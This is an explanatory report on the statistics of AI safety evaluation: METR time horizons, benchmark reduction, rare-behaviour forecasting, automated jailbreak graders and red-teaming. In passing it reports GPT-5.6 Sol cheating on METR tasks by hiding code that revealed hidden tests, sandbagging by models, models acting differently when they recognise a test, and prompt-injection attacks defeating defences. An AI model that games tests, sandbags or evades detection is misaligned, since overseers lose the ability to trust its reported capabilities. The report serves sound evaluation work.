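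In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted that year, pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range, so one or two extra successes could raise the estimate noticeably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes, although the model solved around 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. There were only six tasks lasting two to four hours, mostly hacking contests, and the model solved none of them, which lowered the estimate.

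A METR employee replied that the long-run exponential trend still holds when a straight line replaces the curve, and nobody in the exchange showed otherwise. This is a good defence of the trend, but it is less useful for assessing a single model, which requires that model's own horizon.

METR does publish the uncertainty. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. For recent models the intervals are very wide:

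| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from METR (2026), a January post in which one of the original study's main authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 and attributes it to a shortage of very long tasks.

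The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports the interval for Mythos Preview, which METR tested during a limited period in March 2026. When METR added the model to its page in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of a 40-hour working week, this result could not have shown whether Mythos Preview needed them.

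*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* counts 82 tasks, out of 228, that take a person less than four minutes. Opus 4.6 succeeds on those 98% of the time, so they add almost nothing to an estimate of where it starts to fail. An evaluator could remove most of them and lose little information about a current model, but removing a few long tasks might change the result completely.

A March analysis by METR (2026) shows how much a time-horizon estimate can depend on a few tasks. Leaving out the 34 tasks with public descriptions lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop came from five long research-engineering tasks, and Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. In the same analysis,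 counting every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success lowered the estimate from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could then drop more steeply. With more long tasks, the estimate would be less sensitive to such changes.

There is direct evidence that adding tasks makes estimates more precise. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from about 170 tasks to 228, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Even in the larger suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the intervals widen by 14% when they include uncertainty about human times. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

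Comparisons between models are also more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, but every model is tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores. Evaluators can therefore often tell that a new model is better than its predecessor even when they are unsure how good it is.

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to make. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, not counting the time to design them. Long tasks can also go out of date quickly. According to a METR researcher, models had partly saturated MirrorCode, a program-rebuilding benchmark METR made with Epoch, while it was still in development.

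METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The relevant capabilities are still getting harder to measure, as the update's full title indicates.

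A small sample has weakened other evidence about risk too. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey on model use to argue about the danger from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample and the framing and coarseness of the questions.

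### Shrinking a benchmark

Evaluators can choose which items to drop instead of cutting at random. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated models' scores on common benchmarks from a small fraction of the questions, sometimes a hundredth. Their method borrows from educational testing, where examiners use item response theory to compare students who answered different questions. In a standard version of the theory, the chance that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly is

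P = 1 / [1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))]

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Evaluators estimate these values from the results of earlier models. They can then group items that the earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, keep one from each group, and weight it by the size of the group. A new model answers only the items they kept, and the fitted equation predicts the rest.

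Adaptive testing goes further by choosing each item based on the answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this to language models. The information an item gives about ability is *a*² × P × (1 − P), where *a* is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of answering correctly. It is greatest for items with high discrimination whose difficulty is close to the model's ability. An item that the model gets right half the time gives about 13 times as much information as one with the same discrimination that it gets right 98% of the time. By that measure, METR's 82 shortest tasks give about as much information about Opus 4.6 as six tasks that it would get right half the time.

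These methods suit frequent checks during training and comparisons between ordinary models, but they can miss a dangerous ability. If ten questions in a 1,000-question benchmark test one dangerous skill, a random selection of 100 questions would drop all ten about 35% of the time. A new model that had learned to answer all ten would gain only one percentage point on the full benchmark. A short version that reproduces scores to within two points would not reliably show that change, even though it could still rank 50 models in almost the right order.

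Selecting the most informative items can make this worse, because it can remove the tasks on which a dangerous new ability would first appear. If no earlier model has solved a task, the task doesn't distinguish between those models, so a procedure that optimises for past differences is likely to drop it.

Item response theory also usually summarises a model's ability with one score, or a few. A sandbagging model like Oak, which underperformed only on hacking puzzles, does not fit that description. If the short version contained few hacking puzzles, the equation would predict Oak's hacking score from its normal results elsewhere and hide its underperformance.

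Adaptive testing avoids part of the problem because it gives strong models hard items, but someone has to know which items are hard. Past results can't show how far an unsolved task is beyond current models. METR's approach can help because human completion time gives a rough measure of a task's difficulty before any model has solved it. Nguyen and Fithian found that this works well over most of METR's range, but among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models. They also warn that the relationship might flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those METR has now.

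Most of the evidence for shortening tests comes from benchmarks with thousands of short questions. Agent tests have far fewer tasks, and a model's average score matters less to a risk assessment than the hardest or most dangerous task it can complete. Evaluators could reasonably cut some routine tasks and still run the hardest and most dangerous ones in full.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

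The rule of three treats all clean sessions alike, even if the model came close to misbehaving in some of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request usually still has a tiny probability of answering it, and that probability varies with the phrasing. The paper measures this "elicitation probability" for every test query, then forecasts the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

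Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred or a thousand queries of the kind the model will face in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each, either from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*).
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

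Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect a straight line. In practical terms, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow:

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
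| 1 in 100 | 10^−6 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2.7, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1.8, or 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 10^−1.2, or 6.5% | Forecast |

Each exponent is two-thirds of the one before it. An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, but a million queries would probably include one that produced a bad answer about once in every 15 tries.

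Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

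The average error was a factor of about 50, or 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Forecasts of how often a query would exceed a set danger level were more accurate, with an average error of about a factor of six when based on 1,000 queries.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and checked whether the substance's keyword appeared anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the keyword more than half the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding where to test further, but an error rate of one in four is too high for a release decision.

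They also tried the method on misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for different assistants and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts for the worst set of instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points when no instructions in the test sample had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, which is when a forecast is most needed. These results should be treated with caution, because the AISI replay of the Mythos 5 attack found that that model's answers to questions were a poor guide to what it did in the middle of a task.

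These forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if an attacker learns from each refusal or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The forecasts also assume that the ten highest test scores already follow the pattern that holds for rarer, higher scores. If one unusual phrasing gets past the model's training in a way that no test query did, the line fitted to those ten scores will not reflect it. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on sets up to 1,000 times the size of the test sample, but models in use can receive billions of queries a day.

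Cost is a further obstacle with agents. Evaluators have no quick way to compute the probability that a model will misbehave at some point in a 50-step session, so they would have to repeat whole sessions. At the $10 that AISI paid on average for a long hacking run, 100 repeats of 1,000 scenarios would cost $1 million. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning queries early when they are clearly not among the worst, because only the ten worst affect the forecast. If 20 repeats were enough to rule out 90% of the scenarios, the total would fall to about $280,000. But 20 repeats can't distinguish a scenario that triggers misbehaviour once in 1,000 sessions from one that never does.

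## Automated graders in place of expert review

An expert who took 15 minutes to read each of the 2,600 sessions in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 would need 650 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Anthropic has a model read and score them instead, but the model's mistakes carry over into every rate and confidence interval that evaluators calculate from its labels.

### Scripts, models and people

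The simplest grader is a script that compares the output with a stored answer or runs a set of tests. It scores the same output the same way every time, but it checks only what its author thought of. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects errors that people found by reading the logs of agents' runs. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks from METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, overly strict margins for numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5. SWE-Bench was too lenient, at least as a guide to useful work, because the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed its tests.

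Open-ended answers need a grader that can interpret text. A small language model, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics card without fees, and its verdicts are easy to reproduce because its weights don't change. But the style of an answer can easily skew those verdicts. A frontier model usually interprets answers more accurately, but it costs more and may grade models from its own developer too leniently. Human experts can recognise harm that the marking scheme doesn't cover, but they are slow and often disagree with one another.

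### Eight graders, the same answers

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) combined 100 harmful requests with nine known jailbreak techniques, such as presenting the request as fiction or asking how people did something in the past. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, each responded to all 900 prompts. Eight graders from five organisations then used the same marking scheme to sort the responses into refusals, evasions (which neither refuse nor give the harmful information), compliance and gibberish. The reference verdict for each response was the majority of three verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

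| Grader | Compliance, Qwen answers | Compliance, Gemma answers | Agreement with reference, Gemma answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 16.9% | 14.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 87.7% |
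| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 87.3% |

One grader classified 1.0% of Qwen's answers as harmful compliance, while another classified 24.8% of the same answers that way. Llama 3.1 8B found no compliance in 900 Gemma answers, while Claude Opus 5 found 179 cases. A developer who used Llama 3.1 8B to test a new safeguard could have concluded that the safeguard stopped every attack.

Llama 3.1 8B's 78% agreement with the reference looks respectable only because refusals are so common. The reference labelled 644 of the 900 Gemma answers as refusals, so a grader that answered "refuse" every time would have agreed with it 71.6% of the time. Llama mislabelled all 128 of the answers that the reference labelled compliant, calling 96 evasive and 32 refusals, but this lowered its agreement by only 14 points. Qwen3-8B agreed with the reference almost as often as Claude Opus 5 did, although Qwen recognised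 42 of the 128 compliant answers and Claude recognised 117.

The small graders seem to have judged answers by their style. The marking scheme described evasion partly in terms of fiction, role-play and general overviews, but several jailbreaks produce harmful answers in those forms. Among the Gemma answers that the reference labelled compliant, 63 came from past-tense prompts. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B marked none of these as compliant, and gpt-oss-20b marked 62.

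The graders that avoided the problem were either larger or reasoned before answering, whereas the small ones answered with a single word. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20b gave a slightly higher compliance rate than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Bin Safi did not test whether letting the small graders reason first would help.

### A free check and its limits

Bin Safi proposes reporting how many answers the grader put in each class, a check that needs no human labels or extra computing. Llama 3.1 8B classed 720 of the Gemma answers as refusals, 180 as evasions and none as compliance. Anyone who saw 180 evasions and no compliance would have a reason to read some of the evasions.

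With several graders, the check flags a grader as suspect if it uses a class at most a third as often as its peers do, provided that at least one of them uses it for 10% or more of the answers. A later version compares each grader's count with the second-highest count and ignores graders that do no better than always answering "refuse". Without these safeguards, one poor grader that labelled nearly half of the Qwen answers compliant would have made Llama 3.3 70B look suspect. On both sets of answers, the check flagged only the three smallest graders in the table.

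But the rule doesn't work when harmful answers are rare. On answers from another model, Phi-4-mini, no grader reported more than 8.6% compliance, so the rule did not apply. Yet Llama 3.1 8B had recognised only 2 of the 41 answers that the reference labelled compliant. Compliance would probably also be below 10% for a well-protected frontier model, so the rule is least useful for the models that look safest.

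The study also has no ground truth, since the reference is another model. Volunteers labelled a small sample, and their labels imply compliance rates of 27% for the Qwen answers and 28% for the Gemma answers, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% from the reference on the same samples. This suggests that the graders reporting the most compliance were closest to the truth. But the volunteers used a different scheme with six classes, and the weighted samples were equivalent to only 59 and 33 independent answers. The volunteers agreed with less than half of the reference's "evasive" labels, and people also find it hard to tell evasion from compliance.

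### Changed attacks, models and topics

Bin Safi's small graders mostly missed harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), published in March, found a large number of false alarms. Its researchers used five attack methods on four open models, with 100 harmful requests. They kept only the answers that a grader called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. The labellers considered 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

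The researchers then tested four other graders, all built to detect unsafe content, on 2,746 of these answers. Half were harmful, so random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy depended on which model had written the answers. When the requests were harmful and used no jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B.

Given one harmful and one harmless answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a grader called JailJudge rated the harmful one higher in 48% to 64% of pairs, depending on the attack. Accuracy also varied by topic, and keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised the average to 70%. Adding more graders did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same wrong judgment.

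False alarms matter most when an attacker gets many tries. Best-of-N, one of the attacks, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and is counted as successful if the grader flags any of the answers. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 harmless answers will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks and the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

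The paper's title overstates how bad graders are in general. The researchers kept only flagged answers, which excluded nearly all of the many plain refusals in an ordinary batch, and these are easy to grade. It also excluded every harmful answer that StrongREJECT had missed. The study therefore shows that graders do badly on difficult cases, but it mainly measures false alarms and can't show how much harm goes unnoticed.

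### Misses and false alarms on the same sample

In two other studies, people checked both flagged and unflagged answers, so the results can show both kinds of error. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three frontier models with harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all 1,440 answers, and two experts checked 270 of them. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take spoken requests. Its grader was a small Mistral model fine-tuned on human safety judgements, and people checked 500 of the grader's verdicts.

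| | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Said and Sani) | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 270 | 500 |
| Harmful, according to people | about 195 | 186 |
| Harmful answers missed | 26 (13%) | 3 (1.6%) |
| False alarms | 10 (13% of harmless answers) | 43 (14% of harmless answers) |

The grader in Said and Sani's paper missed about 13% of the harmful answers. The paper gives a miss rate of 9.6% because it divides the 26 misses by all 270 answers, including harmless ones that had no harm to miss. It also reports that the grader raised 10 false alarms and that 94.4% of its flags were correct, so the grader must have flagged about 179 answers and been right about 169 of them. Adding the 26 it missed gives about 195 harmful answers, the correct denominator for the miss rate. The false alarm rate also rises, from 3.7% to about 13%, when the false alarms are divided by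 only the harmless answers.

The experts' labels are also imperfect. Cohen's kappa between the experts was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the grader's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the experts.

In all 43 false alarms in the study by Lin and colleagues, the model refused and then added harmless text on the same subject, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. The grader flagged these answers because of their subject. For a risk assessment, false alarms are better than misses, because a person can dismiss 43 false alarms fairly quickly but won't see the misses unless they also read unflagged answers.

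The fine-tuned Mistral grader missed only 1.6% of harmful answers. When Bin Safi tried an ordinary Mistral 7B as an additional grader, it recognised 2 of the 152 Qwen answers that were compliant according to the reference, and none of the 128 Gemma ones. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different attacks and standards, but it suggests that training a small grader for the task may matter more than replacing it with a large one.

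### Correcting for a known error rate

If evaluators know how often a grader errs, they can correct the rate it reports. The grader flags some harmful answers correctly and some harmless ones by mistake, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

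This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders in the same way.

Suppose a grader flags 10% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of harmful answers is then 0.05 / 0.82, or 6.1%. In a batch of 1,000 answers, 61 would be harmful. The grader would flag 53 of them, along with 47 harmless answers. Nearly half its flags would be wrong, even though it correctly passes 95% of harmless answers.

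Correcting for grader error can also raise the measured rate of unsafe answers. Said and Sani reported that 64.8% of their 1,440 answers were unsafe. The sensitivity and specificity from their sample were both about 0.87, which gives a corrected rate of 70%.

Evaluators have to estimate the two error rates from answers that people have labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity in the example were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be zero, because false alarms alone would explain all the flags.

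Small calibration sets therefore leave a lot of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of scientific peer review. It estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 from 70 cases and a specificity of 0.968 from 94 cases, of which the grader got three wrong. With so few cases, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99. For an observed rate of 10%, that range alone would put the corrected rate between about 1% and 10%.

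### When the error rates change

To save on human labels, an evaluator might measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. This works only if the grader's error rates are the same on each model's answers, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives good reason to doubt that. A new model might add long safety explanations to its refusals, which would lower specificity, or put harmful answers into stories, which would lower sensitivity. If sensitivity in the example fell from 0.87 to 0.40 and the grader still flagged 10% of answers, the true rate of harmful answers would be 14%, but an evaluator using the old error rates would report 6.1%.

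Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured such shifts on exam questions with known answers, using Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), the denominator of the correction. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct order. On maths questions, the better of the two graders had nearly the same J for both models (0.64 and 0.67).

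An automated grader can also favour models from its own family. Said and Sani had GPT-4o regrade 150 of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. Both graders rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers as safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. If the 150 answers were evenly divided among the three models tested, that gap amounts to four answers, which is weak evidence of bias but a good reason to check for it.

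*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, found that the correction breaks down when a grader reports no failures. In an extreme example, Llama 3.1 8B reported none in 900 cases. Measured against the reference, its sensitivity was 0 and its specificity for compliance was 1, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

The rule of three has the same weakness because it assumes the grader catches every failure. If the grader flags none of 900 independent answers, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.33% on the failure rate. If the grader catches only a fifth of failures and raises no false alarms, the limit is about 1.7%. If the grader's sensitivity is unknown, the rule can't give an upper limit.

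### A few human labels and many machine ones

Newer methods use fresh human labels for each model. In prediction-powered inference, people label a random sample of the new model's answers, and the grader labels both that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in the large set − grader's rate in the sample)

where λ sets how much weight the grader gets. Suppose that people find harm in 6% of the sample, and that the grader reports 9% in the sample and 10% in the large set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 7%. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor grader gets little weight. In Fiedler's simulations, its 95% intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should, even when the grader's error rates differed greatly between models.

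*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, allowing only error rates that are plausible given the human labels. This makes the estimates steadier but slightly biased. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. Grouping the answers by the grader's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30% when human labels were scarce. A 30% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error only about 16% smaller.

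All of these methods still depend on human labels. In the standard ones, adding machine labels can at best reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times its value with human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels. For the grader in the example, with a true rate of 6.1%, ρ² is about 0.43. Two hundred human labels combined with unlimited machine labels would therefore be about as informative as 350 human labels alone, and the margin of error would shrink from about 3.3 percentage points to 2.5. This is a useful reduction in the expert labeling needed, but it comes nowhere near eliminating it.

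Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, a mistaken assumption about the grader's false-alarm rate biases the estimated failure rate much more than an equally large mistake about its sensitivity. At a true failure rate of 6%, the bias is about 16 times as large. Evaluators who check only whether their grader catches known harmful answers therefore neglect the more important figure, its false-alarm rate.

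### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When a grader sees only an agent's final result, its score can be misleading even if it judges that result correctly. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

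METR normally counts such runs as failures, and it reported how much that choice mattered:

| Detected cheating counts as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result (run discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not reported |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is at least 24 times as long and far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

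Each way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting them as successes credits the model with software work it did not do. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Any cheating that the reviewers missed still counts as success in all three estimates.

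METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Reading the transcripts kept METR from presenting an unreliable time horizon as sound, though it did not produce a reliable one. It also revealed the model's tendency to cheat, which the score alone would have hidden. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch serious problems. But it warned that a later model that appeared to cheat less might just have learned to avoid detection.

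### What else the transcripts contain

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs on τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle customer requests for a simulated airline. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered frontier agents' scores for consistent success by nearly 50%. They also cite cases in which OpenAI's o3 considered sandbagging on a test and then answered honestly. A grader given only the answer can't distinguish these runs from ones in which o3 never considered sandbagging. It would also miss any statement in the transcript that the model is being evaluated.

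People can't read every transcript of a large evaluation, so researchers are automating this step as well. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a tool that traces where each part of a correct answer came from. It checks whether that part appears in the output of a command the agent ran, in material the agent read, or in text the agent typed in itself. An answer typed in without any computation suggests cheating, unless the task allows a direct answer. The tool sends unclear cases to a model grader. If it can't trace part of an answer, it marks that part for review instead of counting it as cheating.

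A run can earn credit it doesn't deserve without any cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests a task had asked for and got credit for them, even though it put them in a new file instead of the required one. Another agent invented a constant whose only justification was that it produced a code matching a clue the agent had seen. Both passes inflate a capability score, but only the second is evidence about the model's propensity to cheat. An evaluator who counted both as cheating would overstate how often the model cheats.

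How strict an automated reviewer should be depends on what it is looking for. For rare and serious acts, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to focus on avoiding missed cases, because there will be few enough flags for a person to check them all. Estimating how often a model cheats is harder because missed cases and false flags both distort the estimate, so someone also has to read a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewer did not flag.

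## Replacing human red-teamers and uplift trials

Graders can judge only what happened during a test, so an assessment also depends on who probed the model. Red-teaming and uplift trials rely on people, which makes them slow and expensive. Evaluators can save most of the expense by using an automated attacker instead of red-teamers, and by giving the model exam questions instead of watching people use it.

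A human red-teamer reads each of the model's replies and adjusts their approach. Some automated attackers now do this too, but a fixed set of questions or stored attacks can't. People can also notice a weakness that nobody planned to test, as AISI's security staff did when agents working on a hacking puzzle attacked outsiders.

An expert can also judge whether an answer would work in practice, which a score on a chemistry exam would not reveal. According to Anthropic, chemists who red-teamed Mythos Preview found that it was good at pulling together the scientific literature, which would save an attacker time, but that its reasoning was sometimes sloppy enough to make the attempt fail.

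### People and automated attackers on the same targets

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates close to zero, usually against a fixed set of attacks or a weak automated attacker. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

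An automated search that revised its attacks based on their results broke 20 of 29 scenarios (69%). More than 500 people attacked the same scenarios in an online competition, and each scenario was broken by at least one of them.

In this comparison, a crowd of up to several hundred people tried each scenario independently, while the automated search had one run of at most 800 queries. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. An evaluator who hires a couple of testers for an afternoon is therefore unlikely to match the crowd.

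Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would help the search a good deal, because its results varied so much between runs. A longer run would probably help less, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The human participants were also at a disadvantage because nobody told them which defences they faced, while the search received a filter's confidence score after each attempt to get past it.

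Evaluators lose much more by relying on stored attacks. With no added defence, a standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard attack succeeded in 30% of cases and the search in 100%.

Automation also did better than manual work in 400 days of records from Crucible, a website where people practise breaking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated any part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

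But a person chose to automate each of these attacks. In 187 of the 347 cases that involved automation, the user also attacked by hand. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, so it is good evidence for giving red-teamers better tools but weak evidence for replacing them. Users who can write such scripts may also be more skilled to begin with.

The records show that automation helps when an attack takes many attempts. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones, and one automated session succeeded only on its 614th. Few people would have had the patience to continue that long by hand. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, partly because people rarely automate easy challenges.

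*AIRTBench* (2025) had AI agents attempt challenges, including several from Crucible, without human help. The agents solved in minutes what had taken people hours. On one challenge, human solvers averaged 41.6 hours and models took 0.4 to 1.4 minutes. The human times probably include nights and weekends, because the average for another challenge was 2,440 hours, or more than three months. No agent solved that challenge, but in the data from Mulla and colleagues, 14 of the 311 users who tried it did. Here too, people did better largely because there were so many of them.

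All three studies date from 2025. Models have become far better at hacking since then, so people's advantage over automated attackers has probably shrunk.

### Stronger attackers and a one-week bug bounty

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 offer newer evidence, though no direct comparison. The company's automated browser test had stopped being informative because attacks on the model almost never succeeded. Anthropic then worked with professional red-teamers, who found new attacks in more complex web environments. Without added safeguards, these attacks succeeded at least once in 62.8% of 129 environments. Anyone who had only the old automated result would have thought the model was nearly immune. The new environments were also harder, however, so the red-teamers' skill explains only part of the difference. (Anthropic's safeguards reduced the figure to 3.9%.)

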